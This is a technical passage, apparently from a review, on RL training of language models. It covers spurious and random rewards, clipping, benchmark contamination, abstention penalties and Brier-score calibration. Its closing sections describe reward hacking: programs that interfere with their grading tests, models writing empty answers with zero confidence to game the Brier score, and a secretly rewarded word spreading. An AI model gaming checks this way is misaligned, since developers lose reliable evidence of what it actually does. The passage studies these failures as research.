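If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, the shift to code would have raised the overall score to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0, or about 59.5%, an increase roughly half as large as the gain from random rewards. The model might use code mainly on easier problems, so Shao and colleagues tested the habit directly by making answers begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%.

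Habits other than writing code are also involved. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing the word "python", the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still raised scores on MATH-500. Repetition may be one of these other habits, since it can keep the model from reaching a result. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that up to about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 ended in repeated text, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model. A reward just for avoiding repetition also raised the Qwen model's score.

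The starting score was also unusually easy to improve. Adding "lorem ipsum", a dummy Latin text, to the prompt raised accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8% without training, compared with 70.8% after training with random rewards. Not every irrelevant prompt helped, however. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results, and argue that training should at least beat ordinary prompting.

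### Why the average update is zero

The gain from random rewards is puzzling because the policy gradient gives the model no direction to move in. If the reward r is independent of the answer y, its average can be taken out of the sum over answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\mathbb{E}[r]\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}[r]\;\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

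The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Without clipping, the expected gradient is also zero in GRPO, because its advantages average zero whatever the answers contain.

The correctness of most rewarded answers doesn't explain why random rewards help, because most of the penalised answers are correct too. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct and eight of the 16 are rewarded at random. On average, six correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and six get −1.

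The policy can move even when its updates average zero, because each update is a random push and the pushes can accumulate, as in the genetic drift described earlier. A habit that starts at 65% is more likely to take over than to die out, so drift could raise the score in some runs. It should lower the score in others, and the average over many runs should stay roughly flat.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing algorithms. RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and doesn't clip, follows the true policy gradient. REBEL approximates a natural-gradient version of it. With random rewards, both left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy flat. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a bandit problem with two equally good options, GRPO also favoured the option that was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient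 did not.

### How clipping could favour likely tokens

These results point to something that GRPO adds to the policy gradient. Shao and colleagues propose that it is clipping, which limits how far repeated updates can move a token's probability. While the probability stays within the limits, the effects of rewards and penalties cancel out on average. Once it rises past the upper limit, clipping stops rewards from raising it further but still lets penalties lower it, so the average update lowers it. Below the lower limit, the average update raises it.

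Clipping therefore pulls each token back towards its probability at sampling, but it doesn't affect all tokens equally. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times that probability, a token that starts at 0.85 is never pulled down, because its probability would have to pass 1.02. A rare token reaches its upper limit after only a small rise. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping shifts probability towards whatever the model already prefers, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

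The pull is one-sided only for tokens with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A choice with a probability of 65% can rise to its upper limit of 78%, so the argument doesn't directly explain why the model began using code more often. But the 65% is an average over problems, and the model may have been almost certain to use code on some of them.

Shao and colleagues then trained without clipping and found no reliable gain from random rewards, which had raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping. Runs in which they switched clipping off varied widely, and a few reached high scores by chance. In other runs, they made only one update per batch, so that clipping never applied. These runs were more stable, but they had only an eighth as many updates, which gave the model less opportunity to change.

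Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper. In a February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation.

### Runs that improve without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, published at ICLR 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards and the same settings as Shao and colleagues, except that their prompt asked for the final answer in a box. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with clipping sometimes declined. Tightening the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.15 or 0.1 made little difference. With six runs at each limit, some runs failed and the successful ones ended at about 70% on MATH-500.

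Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Chen and colleagues calculate that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction to it, and conclude that the correction can't provide a useful signal. This doesn't quite follow, because with random rewards the larger part has no consistent direction, so its sum over n samples grows only with the square root of n. The sum of a small correction that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to n, and at a ratio of 17 it would catch up after 17², or 289, samples. The training runs are therefore better evidence against the clipping explanation than the calculation is.

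Clipping did have a clear effect on entropy, which fell with clipping and rose without it. The covariance formula that Cui and colleagues derived predicts no change here, since random advantages are unrelated to probability. But it leaves out smaller, second-order effects. For a choice between two options with probabilities β and 1 − β, Chen and colleagues find that an unclipped update with step size η changes entropy on average by

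$$\Delta H\approx-c\,\eta^2\left[1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right]$$

where c is a positive constant that depends on the group size. Entropy falls if the likelier option has a probability below 0.824 and rises if it is above. Once a policy is nearly certain, a random push can make it much less certain but hardly any more so. In a sample of 500 training questions, the Qwen model's answers were lopsided enough for entropy to rise on 358.

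Accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell, so a loss of randomness doesn't explain the gains either. When Chen and colleagues switched to harder training problems from past AIME competitions, clipping still lowered the Qwen model's entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B (a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers), did improve on those problems early in training. In a separate run without clipping, the Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 as its gradients exploded.

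Chen and colleagues think that what matters is how often the model is already right. They calculate how much of the credit due to correct answers a random reward misdirects. If n of the G rollouts in a group are correct, the average loss, measured before dividing by the standard deviation, is

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

When n of the G rollouts in a group are correct, the loss is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, this is 4 with eight correct rollouts and 1.75 with 14, so a model that is usually right has less to lose. The loss equals all the credit that a perfect verifier would have given the correct answers, so random rewards give them none on average. The formula helps explain why strong models fluctuate less under random rewards, but not why they would improve.

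### Benchmark problems in the training data

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each benchmark problem and checked how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
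| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench, which was released after the model.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards, but on AIME 2025 every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Differences of a point or two mean little on such small test sets.

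*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with unreliable rewards activates a circuit in the model that retrieves memorised answers. The researchers could raise or lower performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening certain parts of this circuit.

There is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much of MATH-500. This helps explain why its score could rise so far, but not what pushes the policy towards memorised answers when the average update is zero. The long arithmetic expressions were new to the model, but they also differ from competition problems in other ways, so the failure of random rewards on them doesn't show that memorisation caused all of the gain elsewhere.

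Memorisation may not explain the gains of other models. Chen and colleagues argue that it can't, because QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama model improved too. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because QwQ comes from the same developers as Qwen, and the paper describes the distilled model's base and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500 in one passage but treats the Llama family as uncontaminated in another. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) went beyond mathematics and found that random or wrong rewards helped a Llama model on only two of the tasks it tested, Operation and Counterfactual.

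*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for the format and length of its answers produces gains on newer benchmarks, and also with clipping removed. Unlike a random reward, this one depends on what the model writes, so it can steer the policy towards useful habits without checking whether the answer is correct.

### Narrow and broad sets of prompts

Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. They drew each reward at random between 0 and 1 and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Training on the mathematics problems reproduced the gain, while training on the WildChat prompts improved the MATH score only a little and lowered the AMC score. Entropy stayed low with the mathematics problems, but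 with the WildChat prompts it jumped at the first step and remained high.

They repeated the comparison with OLMo 3, a model whose scores don't normally rise with random rewards. The table shows the results for a version already fine-tuned on worked examples. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Test | Before training | After 400 steps on 100 mathematics prompts |
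|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86% | about 32% |
| MMLU | about 65% | 62% |
| IFEval | about 79% | 77% |

The damage was mostly in mathematics, and entropy fell slightly. With 10,000 mixed prompts, entropy rose sharply around step 400 and all three scores collapsed together.

Clay and colleagues explain both results by what the model tends to sample. They argue that on a narrow set, random rewards fall mostly on answers that are already likely and make them even more likely, which helps if those answers are right. On a broad set, random rewards reinforce any response to any prompt and gradually erase what the model has learned.

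This explanation has two problems. First, likely answers get more of the chance rewards but also more of the chance penalties, so the two should cancel in an algorithm that subtracts the group average. Second, OLMo 3 started at 86% on GSM8K, so strengthening its usual answers should have helped. The narrow and broad sets also differed in subject, size and how often each prompt came up, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. It does show that the same random-reward procedure can improve one model's mathematics and ruin another's.

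### What a control run can show

The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) considers the cause still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the cause, a rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, because coin-flip rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

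In the entropy experiments by Jin and colleagues, discussed earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy more than doubled under very different training variants. Without a random-reward run, we cannot tell how much of the gain they shared came from the verifier.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a standard control. The control needs several random seeds, because scores rise in some runs and fall in others. Subtracting the control's gain from the gain with correct rewards still doesn't isolate the effect of the correct rewards, because the two models reached their scores in different ways. The model rewarded for correct answers moved back towards prose, while the one rewarded by coin flips kept writing code.

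A control on one model also can't show whether a method works on others. Shao and colleagues reran two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, didn't improve other models. On OLMo2-7B, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers left the score roughly flat, while rewards for correct answers raised it substantially. That difference is much better evidence that the model learned from the verifier.

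## Scoring rules that make a model guess, abstain or state its confidence

A model that doesn't know an answer can either guess or say "I don't know". Which habit training reinforces depends on the scores the developer assigns to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Suppose that a correct answer to a factual question earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

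$$p-c\,(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Penalty c | Answer only if p exceeds | Average reward at p = 0.3 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. A penalty can change this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, then a model with a 0.6 probability of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering when c = 1, but loses 0.6 points on average when c = 3, so it does better to abstain.

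Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct, p, exceeds t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer, where c = t/(1 − t). Giving 75% credit for abstaining is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

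### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Their argument has two parts. First, a model that fits its pretraining text well will produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none. Birthdays, for instance, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

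Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. The second part of the argument is that developers have little incentive to do this, because most benchmarks set the penalty c to zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. A developer who picks models, data and algorithms by these scores will tend to pick the ones that lead to the most guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can decide whether to guess or abstain based on how heavily errors are penalized.

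This argument is about tests, which affect a model's behaviour through developers' decisions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The link is more direct in RLVR, because a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else sets c = 0 during training.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents a revised argument and an experiment on four leading models. The experiment used the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark and tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The scores imply that the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts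 only correct answers would therefore rank the version with the safeguard lower.

When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less striking because the researchers used a different procedure there, which picked the better of two answers and never abstained.

*Innovation* (2026) criticizes an earlier framework in this line of work, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, for having no notion of truth beyond the source documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia. The newer argument mostly avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid and erroneous ones from the start, and the criticism doesn't affect the point about scoring.

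In practice, announcing a penalty may not change what a trained model does. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told eleven leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". On tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

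The models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stated penalty rose. The questions may explain part of the difference, since a model can easily fail to recall an obscure fact but nearly always reaches some answer when it works through a mathematics problem. Even on SimpleQA, though, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state how harmful an error would be.

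### When GRPO ignores the penalty

If prompting isn't enough, the next step is to add the penalty to the training reward. In GRPO, this has no effect unless the group contains a third outcome.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Rewards of 1 and −1 are rewards of 1 and 0 doubled and then lowered by 1. With two correct answers in a group of eight, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 with either pair, and they would be the same if an error scored −100. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so a harsher penalty makes the updates larger but doesn't change their direction within the group.

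This equivalence does not hold if abstention has its own reward. The table shows the advantages in a group with two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers.

| Penalty c | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |
| 20 | +1.05 | +0.95 | −1.00 |

Training discourages abstaining exactly as much as being wrong when c = 0, but encourages abstaining when c = 1. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's average reward is negative, which happens when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below c/(1 + c). Here that share is one third. It is a rough estimate of p, and GRPO applies the guessing threshold to it. At c = 0.5, the threshold is also one third, so abstaining would have an advantage of zero.

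A very large penalty, as in the bottom row, makes being right hardly better than abstaining. Training then pushes the model away from errors but only weakly towards correct answers.

None of this helps a model that always answers. Its groups contain only correct and wrong answers, so there are again two reward levels and c disappears from the advantages. The model gets the same updates whether the penalty for errors is zero or very large, and it can't discover that abstaining can earn a higher reward. If it abstains once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain an abstention. The order of training may therefore matter, since a first stage with rewards of 1 and 0 can suppress the abstentions that a later stage would need to reinforce.

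### Training with three reward levels

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a two-level reward with a three-level one. They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model documents retrieved for each question. The two-level reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-level reward gave 0 for abstaining instead.

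| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, two levels | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, three levels | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The original model already abstained on 7.7% of questions, so GRPO had examples of abstention to learn from. Training with the two-level reward almost eliminated abstentions. Compared with the model trained on the two-level reward, the model trained on the three-level reward gave 3.7 percentage points fewer correct answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the three-level model abstained 84.5% of the time.

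The trade-off is less favourable when the model has no documents to consult. Across four benchmarks, the three-level reward cut the errors of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 61.4% to 12.9%, but it also cut correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. With the two-level reward, errors rose to 70.6% and correct answers to 28.6%.

In the calculation above, the example group has two correct answers and still favours abstaining at c = 1. Wei and colleagues' claim that any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer discourages abstaining is therefore too broad.

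They also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which move the guessing threshold from 50% to 25% and 75%. As expected, the model abstained less often with the lower reward (15.4% of questions) than with the higher one (33.7%). Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero works best, but they measure success by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same rule used in the zero-reward training. If the test also gave half a point for abstaining, the model trained with +0.5 would beat the zero-reward model by 51.6 to 49.2.

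Labelling questions in advance as ones to skip didn't improve on this. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question before training and rewarded the model for abstaining wherever all of them were wrong. This improved results with the two-level reward but slightly worsened them with the three-level one. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

### Raising the price of an error

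Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty. In a later version of their paper, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced correct answers by one point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduced errors by another 3.5 points, but it also reduced correct answers by about 25 points. The higher penalty is better only if an error does at least seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

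On logic puzzles, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while the model still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. At a 97% abstention rate, about a fifth of groups of eight rollouts still contain an attempted answer, so training can still reduce abstention. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything and could not recover, because the updates stop once every rollout abstains.

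Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on a mixture of penalties, with each prompt stating the penalty that applied. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest. Across models trained separately on each penalty, the rise was 34 points. This is a problem for the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, which depends on a single model adjusting to whatever penalty the question states.

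Work from 2026 has extended the approach. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, Jha and colleagues fixed the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining from −0.95 to 0.3. This is equivalent to penalties for wrong answers of about 0.03 to 1.9 when a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. Another method, Abstain-R1, rewards the model for abstaining on questions that can't be answered from the information given and for identifying what is missing.

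### Why a Brier score makes honest confidence pay

"I don't know" conveys only that the model's confidence is below some threshold. A model that states a probability gives the user more to go on, provided the number is honest. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to write an answer followed by a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

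where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to rate weather forecasts.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

$$V=p-p\,(1-q)^2-(1-p)\,q^2$$

Its derivative with respect to q is 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(p − q). The reward therefore rises as long as q is below p and falls once q is above it, so the best confidence to state is exactly p. Rearranging gives

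$$V=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

A model that honestly states its probability p of being right earns p² on average, and misstating p lowers this average by the square of the error. With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1 earns 0.20. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

That second property depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score also makes honesty optimal, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier score in this reward, an honest answer earns less than zero on average whenever p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns zero, so it is then the better choice. In a toy prediction task, Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with this reward gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. The same reward did not cause this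 behavior on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs.

Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many of the questions. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table also includes a separate classifier they trained to predict whether the ordinary RLVR model was right.

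| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 for almost everything, and training worsened its calibration on unfamiliar tests. Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. In mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The gain over the separate classifier is much smaller, though the classifier requires a second large model. The error on unfamiliar questions is still 0.21, so users can't take the stated confidence at face value.

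A model that is right 62% of the time could get a low calibration error by stating 0.62 for every question, even if it couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, the figure was 0.69 with the Brier term and 0.50, no better than chance, without it.

Some of the improvement came from having the model write out its doubts before it stated a number, but the reward mattered much more. Asking the correctness-only model to write out its doubts reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had an error of only 0.09 even when it skipped this step.

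Confidence scores also avoid part of the discovery problem. In a group of eight wrong answers, a rollout that stated a confidence of 0.8 earned −0.64 and one that stated 0.9 earned −0.81, so training can lower the model's confidence step by step. The model doesn't first have to produce a completely new response, such as "I don't know", by chance. But if a user only needs the model to decide whether to answer or abstain, training that decision directly may work better. When Mohamadi and colleagues turned stated confidences into abstentions using the threshold c/(1 + c), the result matched their own method at c = 0 but earned less once errors carried a penalty.

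### When only the format earns a reward

Developers usually add a small reward for putting the answer in the required format, which a program can check by matching a text pattern. On hard questions, this reward can dominate the training signal, as a small length penalty can. If all eight answers in a group are wrong but six are in the right format, those six each get an advantage of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73, however small the format reward is.

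This is harmless if the model only learns to write its answer in the right place, and it can even help, as the format-only reward did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It becomes a diversion if trying to solve the problem makes a properly formatted answer less likely. A long attempt may run out of tokens before it reaches the answer box, while a quick guess never does. Let the long attempt be correct with probability s and properly formatted with probability f, and let the quick guess always be formatted and always wrong. The long attempt earns s + wf on average and the guess earns w, so the attempt is better only if

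$$s>w\,(1-f)$$

With w = 1 and f = 0.7, a model should attempt only problems that it solves more than 30% of the time. Reducing w to 0.1 lowers the threshold to 3%. But when every long attempt in a group fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the smaller w, and the guesses are still reinforced. A developer can avoid this by rewarding format only when the answer is also correct, but then failed attempts don't help the model learn the format. Partial credit for intermediate steps can also reward something other than a solution.

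The correctness reward does little to counter this on hard questions. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on right-or-wrong rewards, including GRPO, implicitly gives more weight to questions the model already answers well.

The clearest observed case of a side reward taking over involves confidence rather than format. When Damani and colleagues continued training a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers and gave them a confidence of 0, which earns the best possible Brier score when the answer is wrong. Applying the reward only to the tokens after the answer prevented this.

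They also found that a model trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers often reached the right answer in its reasoning on other subjects, but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised its accuracy on those subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%. The correctness reward had favoured numbers throughout training, so the format reward was probably not the only cause.

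### How often leading models guess

A useful measure of guessing is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. The SimpleQA scores that Kalai and colleagues published in 2026 imply the following approximate rates for their four models, without the safeguard or a stated penalty.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
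|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 48% |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last if only correct answers count, but second if each error loses a point. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and didn't intend a controlled comparison between models. All four models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. A low error rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that abstained on every question would have an error rate of 0%.

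The rates in this table don't show what penalties the developers used. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the reward functions behind leading reasoning models are undocumented. A model might rarely guess because training penalised errors heavily, because it imitated examples of abstention, or because it checks its answers for consistency before replying. Two models trained with the same penalty could also have different rates if one was better at predicting when its answers would be wrong.

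## Coding tasks with a loophole: honest solutions against exploits

A verifier that runs tests can accept a program that doesn't solve the problem, either because the tests cover too little or because the program interferes with them. Training then gives the same reward to a correct solution and to an exploit, an answer that passes the check without doing the task. A penalty for wrong answers doesn't help, since it applies only to answers the verifier rejects.

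Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, followed this competition through 325 GRPO runs on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and recorded more than 19.3 million rollouts. The reward was

$$r=0.5\cdot[\text{compiles}]+3\cdot[\text{passes the full tests or a weaker check}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A correct program and a successful exploit both earn 3.5. A program that compiles but passes neither check earns 0.5.

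In 305 of the runs, the weaker check let a rollout interfere with the test that graded it. In the other 20, the check covered only the examples printed in the prompt, so a program could pass by reproducing those answers.

Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half the rollouts exploit the loophole. In the version with interference, a rollout counts as an exploit if it weakens the test, even if its solution also works, so onset doesn't always mean that half the programs are wrong. In the version with printed examples, a rollout counts only if it passes every example and fails every other test, which excludes flawed but genuine attempts.

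### How a rare exploit spreads

By default, each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts, 256 in total. If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of containing an exploit, about 23% of batches will contain at least one (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶). Over ten steps, the chance of at least one is 92%.

Its effect then depends on the other rollouts in its group. A lone success in a group of G rollouts has an advantage of √(G − 1), which gives the +2.65 shown earlier for a group of eight. The reward for compiling doesn't change this if all the programs compile.

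| Rollouts per prompt | Rollouts per step | Chance that a 0.1% exploit appears | Advantage of a lone success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 12% | +2.65 |
| 16 | 256 | 23% | +3.87 |
| 32 | 512 | 40% | +5.57 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 64% | +7.94 |

Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt can lead to an earlier onset, which they attribute to the better chance of discovering the exploit. Each rollout has a smaller share of the update in a larger group, but the exploit appears correspondingly more often. While the exploit is still rare and nothing else succeeds, the average update toward it grows with √(G − 1), where G is the number of rollouts per prompt, so it roughly doubles between 16 and 64 rollouts. However, Deng and colleagues measure the onset in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt generates four times as many programs as one with 16, so an earlier onset in steps may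 still come after more rollouts in total.

An exploit gains much less on problems the model often solves honestly. If 12 of the other 15 rollouts in a group are correct, the exploit's advantage is +0.48, the same as each correct program's. If the other 15 all fail because the model can't solve the problem honestly, the exploit's advantage is +3.87.

This may be why the order of the problems matters. Developers often start with easy problems, but in these runs exploitation began earlier with that order than with many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when there are few correct rollouts to reinforce instead of an exploit the model has already found.

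### Why the starting rate does not fix the onset

Deng and colleagues found that a starting model with a higher exploit rate could take much longer to reach the onset than one with a lower rate. The onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe, their term for the combination of a starting model, an order of problems and training settings.

An exploit's starting rate matters less than it might seem, partly because of the softmax function. For an exploit to go from 0.1% of samples to 50%, its logit has to rise by log 999, or 6.9, relative to the alternatives. From 1%, it has to rise by 4.6. A tenfold higher starting rate therefore reduces the required rise by only a third, although the rarer exploit's logit also rises more slowly at first because the model samples it less often.

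Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a closer link between starting rate and onset. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one word, then repeated the experiment with different words.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
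| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Training took longer to find rarer words, but it found them all. The three lowest frequencies match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. If Prime Intellect measured them by counting appearances in 640 stories, the order of the rarest words could easily be due to chance.

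The two results are compatible because Prime Intellect changed only the secret word, while different starting models also differ in how well they solve problems honestly. When the company kept the word the same and changed the open task, the time the model took to adopt the word changed too. The task was to write short texts that met up to nine conditions, such as using no commas. The secret word appeared in half the texts after 38 steps when the model earned the open reward only by meeting every condition, which it almost never did. This took 77 steps with partial credit for seven conditions, and 47 when only the easiest condition counted, which the model already met.

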